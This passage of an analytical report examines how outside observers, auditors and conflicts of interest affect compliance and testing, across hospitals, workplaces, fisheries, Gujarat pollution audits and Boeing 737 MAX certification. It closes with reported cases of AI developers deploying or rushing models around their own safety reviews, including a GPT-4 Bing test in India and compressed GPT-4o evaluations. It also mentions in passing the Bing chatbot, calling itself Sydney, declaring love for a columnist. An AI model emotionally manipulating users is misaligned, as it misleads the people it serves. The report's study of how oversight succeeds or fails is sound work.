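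Outside visits also seem to help with treating patients, which is much more complicated than cleaning one's hands. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, who were admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

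Of the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of the roughly 1.46 million admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients narrowed the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 830 admissions. If the inspections caused that whole difference, they prevented about 290 deaths among the patients admitted during them.

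The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in the death rate, 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points, almost reaches zero. The researchers also checked the result by shuffling the inspection dates at random 1,000 times. The real fall was larger than 99.5 per cent of the changes from the shuffled dates. In major teaching hospitals the death rate fell further, from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent.

The design is persuasive because the hospitals didn't choose the week. A hospital that knew the date could have postponed difficult operations, but the number of admissions, the reasons for them and the procedures performed were similar to those in other weeks. What the staff did differently is unknown. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in their other measures, which included a common hospital infection and deaths from cardiac arrest. Whatever improved might have been attention or staffing rather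 than adherence to any written procedure.

Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, had thought the distraction of an inspection could well make care worse. He calls an inspection "an enormous fire drill" in Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). Care apparently didn't get worse, which is the best evidence against the view that outsiders usually spoil complicated work. However, a few inspectors spread over a whole hospital, whom a surgeon may never meet, are less distracting than guests standing between a technician and his plot.

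Studies of accreditation are less relevant because they mostly compare hospitals with and without a certificate, or with better and worse scores, rather than weeks with and without a visitor. Their results are mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, lists 15 studies that found positive effects on patients and five that did not. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* reports no significant improvement and a possible rise in in-hospital deaths, perhaps because accredited hospitals received sicker patients.

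### Workplaces after the inspector has left

The effect of a hygiene auditor on the wards disappeared within about an hour. A safety inspector who can issue a citation may have a more lasting effect, because a guard that a factory fits to a machine stays in place after the inspection.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that safety officials had picked at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others (confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 per cent), and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. There was no sign of lost jobs or sales.

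The study isn't quite a randomised trial, although its title makes it sound like one. Reviewers for the US Department of Labor noted that the researchers didn't know which workplaces had been in the original draw, so they had to construct their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over whom they visited. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate, though they were reassured that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections.

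The same three researchers later studied a federal programme for which they did have the lottery results. It covered 13,251 dangerous workplaces, mostly factories, between 2001 and 2010. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the philanthropy that supported the work, being selected for the inspection list reduced serious injuries by 3 per cent over four years. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the workplaces on the list, so an actual inspection reduced serious injuries by about 4 per cent. The result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

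The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years for each inspection. The longer period may explain part of the difference. The comparison group may too, because inspectors eventually visited about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes a simple comparison understate the effect. The smaller estimate is still safer for deciding whether there is any effect, because the researchers committed to the method behind it before they saw the results, just as a test team should fix its scoring rule in advance.

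Two further evaluations of the programme disagree. In *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program*, Cave, Dieterle and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 2,520 workplaces to a warning letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. They found no significant effect on injuries or on later breaches of the rules. Practical problems had left the trial too weak to detect an effect of useful size, so they also compared 7,045 workplaces whose past injury rates fell on either side of the threshold for enforcement, and again found no significant effect. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) also compared workplaces on either side of a cutoff, but estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injury cases per 100 full-time workers, mostly in manufacturing.

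Together, these studies suggest that a modest, lasting reduction in injuries is more likely than no reduction. But injury rates don't directly measure how closely workers follow procedures. An inspected factory might become safer by buying better equipment while its workers follow instructions as loosely as before.

### Observers on fishing boats

Regulators place observers on fishing boats for weeks at a time. These observers are a little like the evaluators who will work inside AI companies, and they keep records that researchers can compare with the captain's.

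Greenland bans nearly all discarding of fish at sea. Skippers must weigh and log whatever they throw away, and have an obvious reason to under-report it. Snyder and Erbaugh (2020), in *Fishery observers address arctic fishery discards*, examined the logbooks for roughly 130,000 hauls by 213 vessels between 2012 and 2018. They matched hauls made with an observer aboard to hauls made without one. The strictest comparison required the same vessel, licence owner, gear, main species, year and fishing area. Skippers reported 36 to 39 kilograms more discarded fish per haul when an observer was aboard.

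It is much more likely that having an observer made skippers write down more of what they always did than that it made them break the rules more. If an outsider at an AI test only made testers keep a more honest log, that would still improve the test's integrity.

Snyder and Erbaugh also reject the idea that the observers deterred discarding, but their data show only the net change in what skippers reported, which isn't enough to tell. Suppose a skipper discards 100 kilograms per haul when alone and logs 20. If an observer's presence makes him cut his discards to 60 kilograms and log all of them, reported discards rise by 40 kilograms while actual discards fall by 40.

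Comparisons like this also depend on which boats carry observers. If observers mostly sail on large vessels, the catch on observed trips will look different even if nobody changes how they fish. Duarte and Cadrin (2024), in *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data*, call this a deployment effect. They tested the usual statistical methods on simulated fleets with a known amount of bias. Comparing the average observed trip with the average unobserved one gave an accurate estimate only when there was no deployment effect. Comparing consecutive trips by the same boat worked better, but became unreliable once observers covered more than about 60 per cent of trips.

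Comparisons of AI evaluations with and without outsiders will have the same problem, because developers and institutes probably give the most attention to the most capable models, which are also the hardest to test.

Fishing crews can also behave well on observed trips in ways that mislead regulators about their other trips. Duarte and Cadrin give the example of a captain who takes an observer to an area with less unwanted catch. Crews can have a strong incentive to do this. Faunce and Barbeaux (2011), in *The frequency and quantity of Alaskan groundfish catcher-vessel landings*, explain that Alaskan fishers could decide, within limits, when and where to carry an observer. Managers then applied the rate of unwanted catch on observed trips to unobserved ones, so one trip with little unwanted catch lowered the estimates for many others.

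There is some evidence of such a gap in New England, where observers covered between 14 and 32 per cent of trips in the main groundfish fishery from 2010 to 2019. The *SSC Sub-Panel Peer Review Report* says that one analysis pointed to possible unreported catch on unobserved trips, if the observed trips were representative. Regulators there have since raised the target for monitoring, by people or cameras, to 100 per cent. Similarly, if an AI developer chooses which test run an outsider attends, its staff could follow the procedure perfectly during that run, and the outsider would learn little about the others.

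### An audience in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied how audiences affect performance for over a century, mostly by giving people a task to do alone or in front of others. In 1965 Robert Zajonc tried to explain why an audience sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't. He proposed that the presence of others makes people more aroused, and that arousal makes them more likely to do whatever comes most naturally. That is usually the right thing for an easy or well-practised task, but often the wrong thing for a difficult one. Lumen Learning's *Group Performance* gives tying a lab apron behind one's back as an example of a task people do worse in front of others.

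Bond and Titus, in *Social facilitation* (1983), pooled 241 studies with nearly 24,000 participants. An audience made people faster at simple tasks, but slower and less accurate at complex ones. It also made them slightly more accurate at simple tasks, though that result could disappear if enough studies that found no effect were never published.

These effects were small. In a typical experiment, the presence of others accounted for 0.3 to 3 per cent of the variance in participants' performance. For two groups of equal size, that is a gap of roughly 0.11 to 0.35 standard deviations between their averages. If an audience impairs a task by that much and scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person working alone would beat a randomly chosen person with an audience 53 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the audience had no effect.

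Newer research fits this pattern less neatly. van Meurs, Greve and Strauss reviewed 82 studies of physical tasks with 7,008 participants. An audience generally helped with tasks that depend on physical fitness, but results were mixed for those requiring coordination under time pressure or precision. FORRT's *Social Facilitation* describes a 2020 attempt to repeat one of Zajonc's best-known experiments, which used cockroaches. The cockroaches ran more slowly in front of other cockroaches on both simple and complex tasks, whereas Zajonc's theory predicts that they would run faster on the simple ones.

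The audience's purpose may also matter. Some psychologists disagreed with Zajonc, arguing that people react to the prospect of being judged rather than to the presence of others. *Social Facilitation and Motor Performance*, an analysis of 39 studies of physical tasks, partly supports them. People did slightly better when others were merely present and worse when the others were evaluating them. Outsiders at an AI test are nearly always there to judge in some way.

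The participants in these experiments had little reason to cheat, and the researchers measured speed and errors rather than willingness to follow a rule. The findings can still help us guess which parts of a test are most at risk. An audience shouldn't do much harm to a simple task, such as starting an approved script that staff have rehearsed ten times, but it might disrupt a complex one, such as working out why the sandbox has just crashed. Zajonc's idea also implies that people fall back on habit in front of guests, and the Greeneville technician's habit, by his own account, was to stop updating his plot.

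### How a visit turns into a shortcut

The most obvious way observers can shorten a test is through their timetable. If they have flights to catch, a test that would have run into Thursday has to finish on Wednesday. Even an observer who is in no hurry can have this effect. Duarte and Cadrin note that a fishing captain may cut a trip short because carrying an observer costs money. A developer that uses staff time and secure office space to host an evaluator might feel similar pressure to finish early.

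Staff may also be afraid to fail in public. They might choose an easier task for the run that visitors attend, retry a failure, or put off an awkward check until the visitors have left. The experiments on physical tasks suggest that being judged makes people clumsier, not that it makes them cut corners. The evidence that it makes people cut corners is mostly common sense and a few cases such as the improvised demonstration off Perpignan, where the captain's motive is unknown.

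Someone distracted by a visitor's question can forget a step and save time without intending to. PsyBlog's *What Is Social Facilitation In Psychology?* mentions a 1933 experiment in which flashing lights and loud noises affected performance much as an audience did. So distraction alone, without nerves or embarrassment, could explain some of the laboratory results.

Stopping a procedure is harder when outsiders are watching, because the person who stops it has to tell a colleague, quite possibly a senior one, in front of strangers that something has gone wrong. This seems likely to matter a good deal, but none of the field studies measured how often people object with and without outsiders present.

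People may also relax because they believe someone else is checking. A developer's engineer might skim the logs on the assumption that the government institute will go through them, while the institute's staff assume the developer already has. In a hypothetical example, if one careful reviewer misses 10 per cent of errors, two working independently would together miss only 1 per cent. But if each relied on the other and missed 40 per cent, together they would miss 16 per cent, more than the one careful reviewer would miss alone.

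### When the shortcut pays

A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how being watched could make a team follow procedures more closely or less closely.

Suppose that a crash has spoiled part of a scored run, and that the procedure requires the team to repeat it. Skipping the repeat saves the team b, in units of, say, a day's work. Someone recognises the shortcut with probability p, and the team then loses L, because it has to redo the whole evaluation and explain itself. An audience adds s to the cost of delay, since people are sitting there waiting. By taking the shortcut the team gains b + s for certain and loses pL on average. The shortcut therefore pays when

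b + s > pL

Let b be 2 and L be 50.

| Who is watching | p | s | Gain from the shortcut, b + s | Expected loss, pL | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 | Repeats the run |
| An inexpert customer | 0.06 | 3 | 5 | 3 | Takes the shortcut |
| An expert inspector | 0.30 | 3 | 5 | 15 | Repeats the run |

The unwatched team follows the procedure, but only narrowly, because the expected loss from taking the shortcut is 2.5 and the gain is 2. When the customer is watching, the gain rises to 5. The expected loss rises only to 3, because he is very unlikely to spot the shortcut, so the team takes it. The inspector keeps everyone waiting just as long, but she would probably notice the shortcut, which makes the expected loss higher than it is with the customer.

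The team is indifferent when the probability of recognition is (b + s)/L. It repeats the run if that probability is above 4 per cent when nobody is waiting, or above 10 per cent when the customer is in the room. The result for the customer depends heavily on how much pressure he brings. If s were 0.5 instead of 3, the team would gain 2.5 from the shortcut but expect to lose 3, so it would repeat the run even with him there.

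Each step also has its own probability p. An inspector may be very likely to notice that nobody repeated a run but have no chance of noticing that someone tuned the prompts on the scored tasks a week earlier. A team could then follow the procedure closely where she can see and carelessly elsewhere, as the transplant ward staff seem to have done with their extra hand cleaning.

The model leaves out a great deal. It treats a shortcut as a decision, so it doesn't cover the engineer who forgets a step in the middle of a conversation, or the one who has doubts and doesn't like to raise them. It treats the team as having one set of interests, although a junior engineer may be blamed for a shortcut that mostly benefits the sales department. It also assumes that people know p, which they could easily misjudge when they have never met the visitor.

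People have reasons to follow a procedure other than the fear of getting caught. In Kaohsiung, staff cleaned their hands more than half the time when they did not know anyone was watching. A model of behavior that leaves out professional conscience will predict too many shortcuts, or predict the right number for the wrong reason. L also counts only the team's own losses. If the skipped run would have revealed that the AI model could break into computer networks, most of the harm would fall on other people, so a team that calculated correctly could still make a terrible choice.

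Finally, using the same L for every audience assumes that anyone who recognises the shortcut will act on it. A customer who wants the product soon might prefer to ignore it, and so might an auditor who hopes to be hired again. Researchers tried to fix this conflict of interest among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

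## What happens when the observer depends on the organisation being tested?

Factories in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the next contract. An observer can also depend on an organisation for access, if its staff decide what he sees and when, or for expertise, if only its engineers know the product well enough to say what needs testing. The Gujarat experiment dealt mainly with financial dependence. The American regulators who tested Boeing's 737 MAX had no contract with Boeing to lose, but a remark by the company's staff may still have spoiled one of their tests.

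### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, set up an audit system because government inspections had failed to keep factories within pollution limits. The most polluting factories had to use an engineering college or a similar institution as their auditor. Factories in the next most polluting class each hired a private firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

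*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. This happened even though the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running.

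Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new audit system for two years, while 240 others stayed under the old one. In the new system, the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later. Duflo and colleagues call these backchecks.

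In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

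The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just under the legal limit. The table shows what share of the readings for particles in chimney smoke fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7 per cent of factories over the limit for particles, while the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. It seems likely that many auditors wrote down a passing number instead of a true reading. Many of their readings fell just below the limit, and the back-checks found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean chimney would have had no reason to report a barely legal one. Factories knew the date of an audit in advance, so they could run their cleaning equipment that day and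 switch it off afterwards. That could account for some of the gap without any dishonesty by auditors, but it wouldn't explain why so many readings fell just below the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced that to about 5 per cent. It also cut the average gap between the pollution levels that auditors reported and those in the back-checks by nearly 70 per cent.

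Some firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so more honestly when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them.

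The factories then reduced their actual pollution. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator was also harshest on these factories. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More honest reports probably reduced pollution because the regulator was prepared to act on them.

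The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than its direction. A few factories under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had reasons to think the high readings were genuine, including those factories' records of past violations. They tentatively put the benefits of the new system at $7,300 per factory and its costs at $1,300, but these figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

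### Which part of the reform worked?

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each part separately. They also thought some parts would fail alone.

| Part of the package | What could go wrong with this part alone | Evidence on its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | The fee might not cover an honest audit | None from the experiment |
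| Flat fee from a central pool | Factories could still pick a lenient auditor | None from the experiment |
| Surprise back-checks | A lenient reputation would still win clients | Tentative: firms that had recently had a back-check reported more accurately at factories under the old system |
| Pay for accuracy | A factory could offer more than the bonus | Reported pollution jumped when it began |

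The jump was large, at 0.26 standard deviations, and it interrupted a decline in reported pollution. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so the researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group. Any other change that affected only those factories at the start of the second year could have caused the same jump.

The auditors' costs also make it unlikely that the bonus alone made them more honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who took real readings instead of inventing them would spend about 26,000 rupees more per audit. The most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate. On those averages, an auditor who cared only about that year's profit would have kept inventing readings. Perhaps auditors feared that the regulator would bar them, or perhaps the bonus mostly influenced those who already took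 readings but altered the results slightly, since honest reporting would have cost them little.

Better evidence on the choice of auditor comes from Italy. Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, but Italy had arguably begun one in 2011. Mayors there used to choose the auditors of their own municipalities' budgets, until the government replaced their choice with a random draw as part of an austerity package. Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement* explains that the rest of the package took effect at once, while each municipality switched to the random draw only when its current auditor's term ended. Researchers could therefore separate the effect of the draw from that of the other measures.

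Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that municipalities improved their budget surpluses and repaid more debt after the switch to randomly assigned auditors, largely because they raised more tax. This suggests that random assignment can help without the rest of the Gujarat package. However, she measured the municipalities' finances, not whether their auditors reported truthfully.

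Letting organisations choose their own auditors doesn't always do much harm. The benefits in Italy were smaller where the auditor had been less likely to fall under the mayor's influence. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues report some evidence from a related study that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, so some factories must have thought an honest audit was worth paying for. They expect reputation to matter more where there are only a few auditors, but they cite recent American experience as a reason to doubt that it is enough without regulation.

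### Reaction times on the 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. On both flights, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide after the second crash. Before letting it fly again, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to know whether pilots could react quickly enough to an MCAS failure.

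Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise a runaway stabiliser and begin to correct it within four seconds. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, this was one reason an MCAS failure was classed as a "major" hazard rather than a more severe one. But early in the aircraft's development, a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. Business Jet Traveler quotes House of Representatives investigators as calling this "inexcusable", although they acknowledged that Boeing had no duty to share the result.

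In July 2019, two FAA pilots faced a simulated MCAS failure as part of recertifying the aircraft. The US Senate Commerce Committee described the test in a December 2020 report, relying mainly on a whistleblower who had worked as an FAA safety inspector. The whistleblower alleged that Boeing officials were present and told the pilots immediately beforehand, "remember, get right on that pickle switch". The pickle switch moves the stabiliser electrically and is a pilot's quickest way to counter MCAS.

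One pilot, from the FAA office that certifies aircraft designs, reacted in about four seconds, as Boeing had assumed. The other, who took about sixteen seconds, came from a different FAA group, which evaluates aircraft partly to decide what training pilots need. That pilot took part only because a second pilot from the certification office was unavailable.

The remark would spoil the measurement because pilots spend much of their reaction time working out what is wrong. An airline pilot has to notice the problem, identify it among whatever else is happening, remember the remedy and reach for the right control. A pilot who has just heard the name of the control can skip most of that, and so will tend to react faster.

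The pilot who reacted in four seconds might have been slower without the hint, so that result is almost no evidence for Boeing's assumption that pilots react within four seconds. The sixteen-second result is still useful, because that pilot took four times as long as Boeing assumed even with the hint.

The whistleblower then ran an informal check on three airline crews during their ordinary simulator training. None came close to four seconds. They took seven, nine and eleven seconds to identify a runaway stabiliser, and between 49 and 62 seconds to finish correcting it. The sample was tiny, and the simulator was for an older model of the 737 without MCAS.

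In an interview, an FAA employee independently confirmed the committee's account of the official test, including its details and results. The investigators believed a second employee they interviewed was the sixteen-second pilot, but a Transportation Department lawyer did not let that person answer questions about the test, citing the aircraft's ongoing recertification.

The committee concluded that the FAA and Boeing officials involved "had established a pre-determined outcome" to confirm the four-second assumption. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence that the remark was made. A Boeing engineer could have made the remark as a friendly reminder, without any plan to fix the result, and the measurement would be just as unreliable. The committee was also careless with at least one detail. It dated the test to July 2019, about four months after the second crash, but wrote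 elsewhere that the test took place more than a year after that crash.

Boeing said it took the committee's findings seriously but did not comment on the specific allegations, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Senate Investigators Fault FAA Over Boeing Jet, Safety*. The company also said the crashes "reshaped our company" and made it focus more on safety, quality and integrity, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Boeing ‘inappropriately coached’ FAA test pilots during review of 737 Max* (2020). The German broadcaster DW reported that the FAA objected to what it called "unsubstantiated allegations" and defended its review as thorough and deliberate.

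By then the FAA had cleared the aircraft to fly again, on condition that airlines updated the flight-control system. One spoiled test doesn't show that this decision was wrong, since the review lasted 20 months and covered much more than reaction times. But it suggests that a regulator's own pilots can produce an unreliable result when the manufacturer is allowed to talk to them just before the test.

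### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The FAA lets qualified companies examine aircraft designs, run tests and issue approvals on its behalf, under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization. Some Boeing employees therefore do the regulator's work while Boeing pays them.

The scheme gives the FAA access to expertise it may lack. In 2013 an official from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that FAA staff "have not been able to keep pace with industry changes". He said they might struggle to understand the equipment they had to certify. A manufacturer's engineers usually understand it, but they also have their careers at the company to consider.

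The House Transportation Committee investigated the original approval of the 737 MAX and found that the scheme created "inherent conflicts of interest", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Business Jet Traveler reported that the committee also documented several cases in which Boeing employees with FAA authority had failed to pass on information to the agency.

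Regulators can also rely too heavily on a manufacturer when they use their own staff to evaluate its product. An FAA board decides what training pilots need for a new aircraft. During its evaluation of the 737 MAX, the board stopped considering MCAS at the request of Boeing's chief technical pilot. In an email to the FAA, he had described the system as "completely transparent to the flight crew" and said that it operated only far outside normal flying conditions.

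Two FAA employees who knew how the board had worked told the Senate investigators that it had been professional and diligent, and that they knew of no pressure from FAA management over its conclusions. They may well have been right, but a diligent board can still overlook a dangerous system if it relies on the manufacturer to tell it which systems matter.

Soon after the Senate report, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. Its sponsors wanted to make the FAA more independent of industry and protect whistleblowers better. The Act included key parts of an earlier bill to let an FAA office investigate retaliation against whistleblowers.

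A year later, the Senate committee published accounts from seven more whistleblowers. According to Flying's *Senate Committee’s 737 Max Report Critical of FAA, Boeing*, the committee concluded that the FAA's oversight of certification "has eroded" and that the process put too much pressure on line engineers and production staff. This is weak evidence about whether the new law worked, because many of the allegations concerned the 737 MAX, which Boeing had developed years before.

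### Money, access and expertise

The Gujarat experiment changed some kinds of dependence much more than others.

| What the observer depends on | How the tested organisation can use it | What the experiment changed |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Hire a more lenient auditor next time | Took the choice of auditor and the payment away from the factory |
| Access | Prepare for the visit, or limit what the observer sees | Added surprise back-checks, but factories still knew the date of the main audit |
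| Expertise | Persuade the observer that a problem doesn't matter | Nothing: the auditors already had the necessary qualifications |

The experiment is therefore good evidence that auditors report more honestly when someone checks their work and the organisation they audit doesn't choose or pay them. It doesn't show that the same reform would help an observer who can't get into the building or doesn't know what to measure. Vannutelli's results suggest that expertise matters even after a reform, because random assignment helped more in municipalities whose auditors had more expertise.

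The Senate committee's difficulties show how much access matters. The committee had a constitutional role in overseeing the FAA and did not depend on it for money, but the Transportation Department's lawyers controlled the committee's access to documents and staff. After 20 months, more than half of its requests for information were still unanswered or only partly answered, and it had interviewed only 10 of the 21 employees it had asked to see.

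Pollution in Gujarat was also fairly easy to audit. The law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a college could repeat a reading at the same chimney with the same kind of equipment. Repeating an AI evaluation takes more cooperation from the developer. In the invented example, a second evaluator could rerun the 24 hacking tasks only if the developer still offered the same version of the model under the same settings. Funding evaluators from a new source would remove one reason for them to be lenient, but it wouldn't give them that access.

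Evaluators need some help from the developer, and some of that help makes a test better. If they want to know the most harm a model could do, they should welcome its engineers' advice on getting better results from it, since they might otherwise underestimate the danger. But advance warning can distort a test of how quickly the developer's security staff notice an attack. If a manager tells the staff beforehand what to look for, the evaluators will measure a response that the staff might never manage without that warning.

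## Have launch dates and partners led AI developers to skip or shorten their own checks?

No public case shows that an outside observer's presence led an AI developer to skip or shorten a safety check. The public complaints are mostly about launch dates, and one is about a business partner that gave users access to a model before a review board had assessed it. Most of the complaints concern OpenAI. That may be because its former staff have talked to reporters and testified in court, rather than because it tests less carefully than its rivals.

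### The Bing test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and builds products on its models. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, they agreed on capability levels that trigger a review before a model is first released or used in another product.

By late 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India, and one of them complained about it that November, according to Fortune (2023). The chatbot became notorious three months later, when a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which it called itself Sydney and said it loved him. Microsoft first told the Times that the Indian test had not used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had. This history comes from *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, a summary by the Indian news site Madhyamam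 of a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026.

Sworn testimony supports the claim that the test came before the board's review. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, was a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against the company. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her account of how Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it. She didn't think that model was very risky. She objected because she wanted the company to get used to following its safety processes reliably before the technology became more powerful. (OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company was still safer than xAI, which Musk founded.)

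Microsoft, the partner in this case, wanted to move faster. It ran this test itself, so there was no outside observer to impress. According to Madhyamam, the New Yorker found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. It is less clear who at OpenAI knew. According to the same summary, OpenAI's leadership was not told about the test, although someone at the company must have known enough to advise against it. Tasha McCauley, a board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it.

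Other evidence also suggests Microsoft was the more impatient of the two. Dixit (2023), in *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report of a similar warning about the chatbot's wider release. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Microsoft vice-president, Yusuf Mehdi, as saying in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". The two companies had agreed to hold the review first, but if a limited release is itself a test, as his remark implies, a review beforehand looks like a delay.

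The review should have kept the model from being used until the board approved it. It failed because Microsoft evidently already had a working copy and could switch it on without the board's consent. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, which would have made it awkward for OpenAI to do more than advise. Microsoft later listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed, which can also be true if the review took place after the test in India.

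A second dispute about the same board did not involve a partner. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She also testified that he was not telling the truth, according to TechYes (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo put this to an expert witness as an assumption to be proved later, so it is weaker evidence than Murati's testimony. Neither account gives a reason for wanting to avoid the board.

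### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework, the approved procedure for testing whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said, according to the Sun Journal's reprint of the article.

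A member of the team that ran the tests gave the newspaper a different account, also anonymously. He agreed that the team had squeezed the evaluations into one week but said this was enough time to complete them. He had anticipated the problem in April and had agreed on a fallback with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Staff rehearsed the tests for several weeks so that they could start as soon as they had the model. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", though she acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. Sources who spoke to Fortune (2024) said testing took nine days.

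Neither side named a test that the team had left out. If staff ran every test in the plan, they rushed but took no shortcut. The fallback was also a good idea, because it gave the company something to launch if the results were bad, but it only helped if a problem was obvious enough to show up within a week. Because of the rush, the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which reads the results and advises the company's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

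OpenAI's own account suggests that GPT-4o's testing was much less rushed. The company says more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to the OECD, describes this as access "for several months before deployment". But GPT-4o launched a little over two months after early March, and testing continued for about six weeks after the launch. The description is easier to defend if "deployment" meant the later release of features that OpenAI had held back.

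The two accounts describe different kinds of testing. In red-teaming, experts improvise ways to provoke dangerous answers. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices, estimates that each expert typically spends about ten hours on it. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a standardised set of tasks, which a specialist team may have spent 10,000 hours developing. OpenAI could therefore have spent months on red-teaming and only a week on capability evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 in early 2023. AI Lab Watch found no sign that METR had received special access to any model since then.

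Outsiders probably had little to do with the rush. The people quoted in the article blamed the launch date. OpenAI had also booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars, and rebooking them would have made a delay more expensive, but nobody quoted gave this as a reason for the rush.

### From months to days

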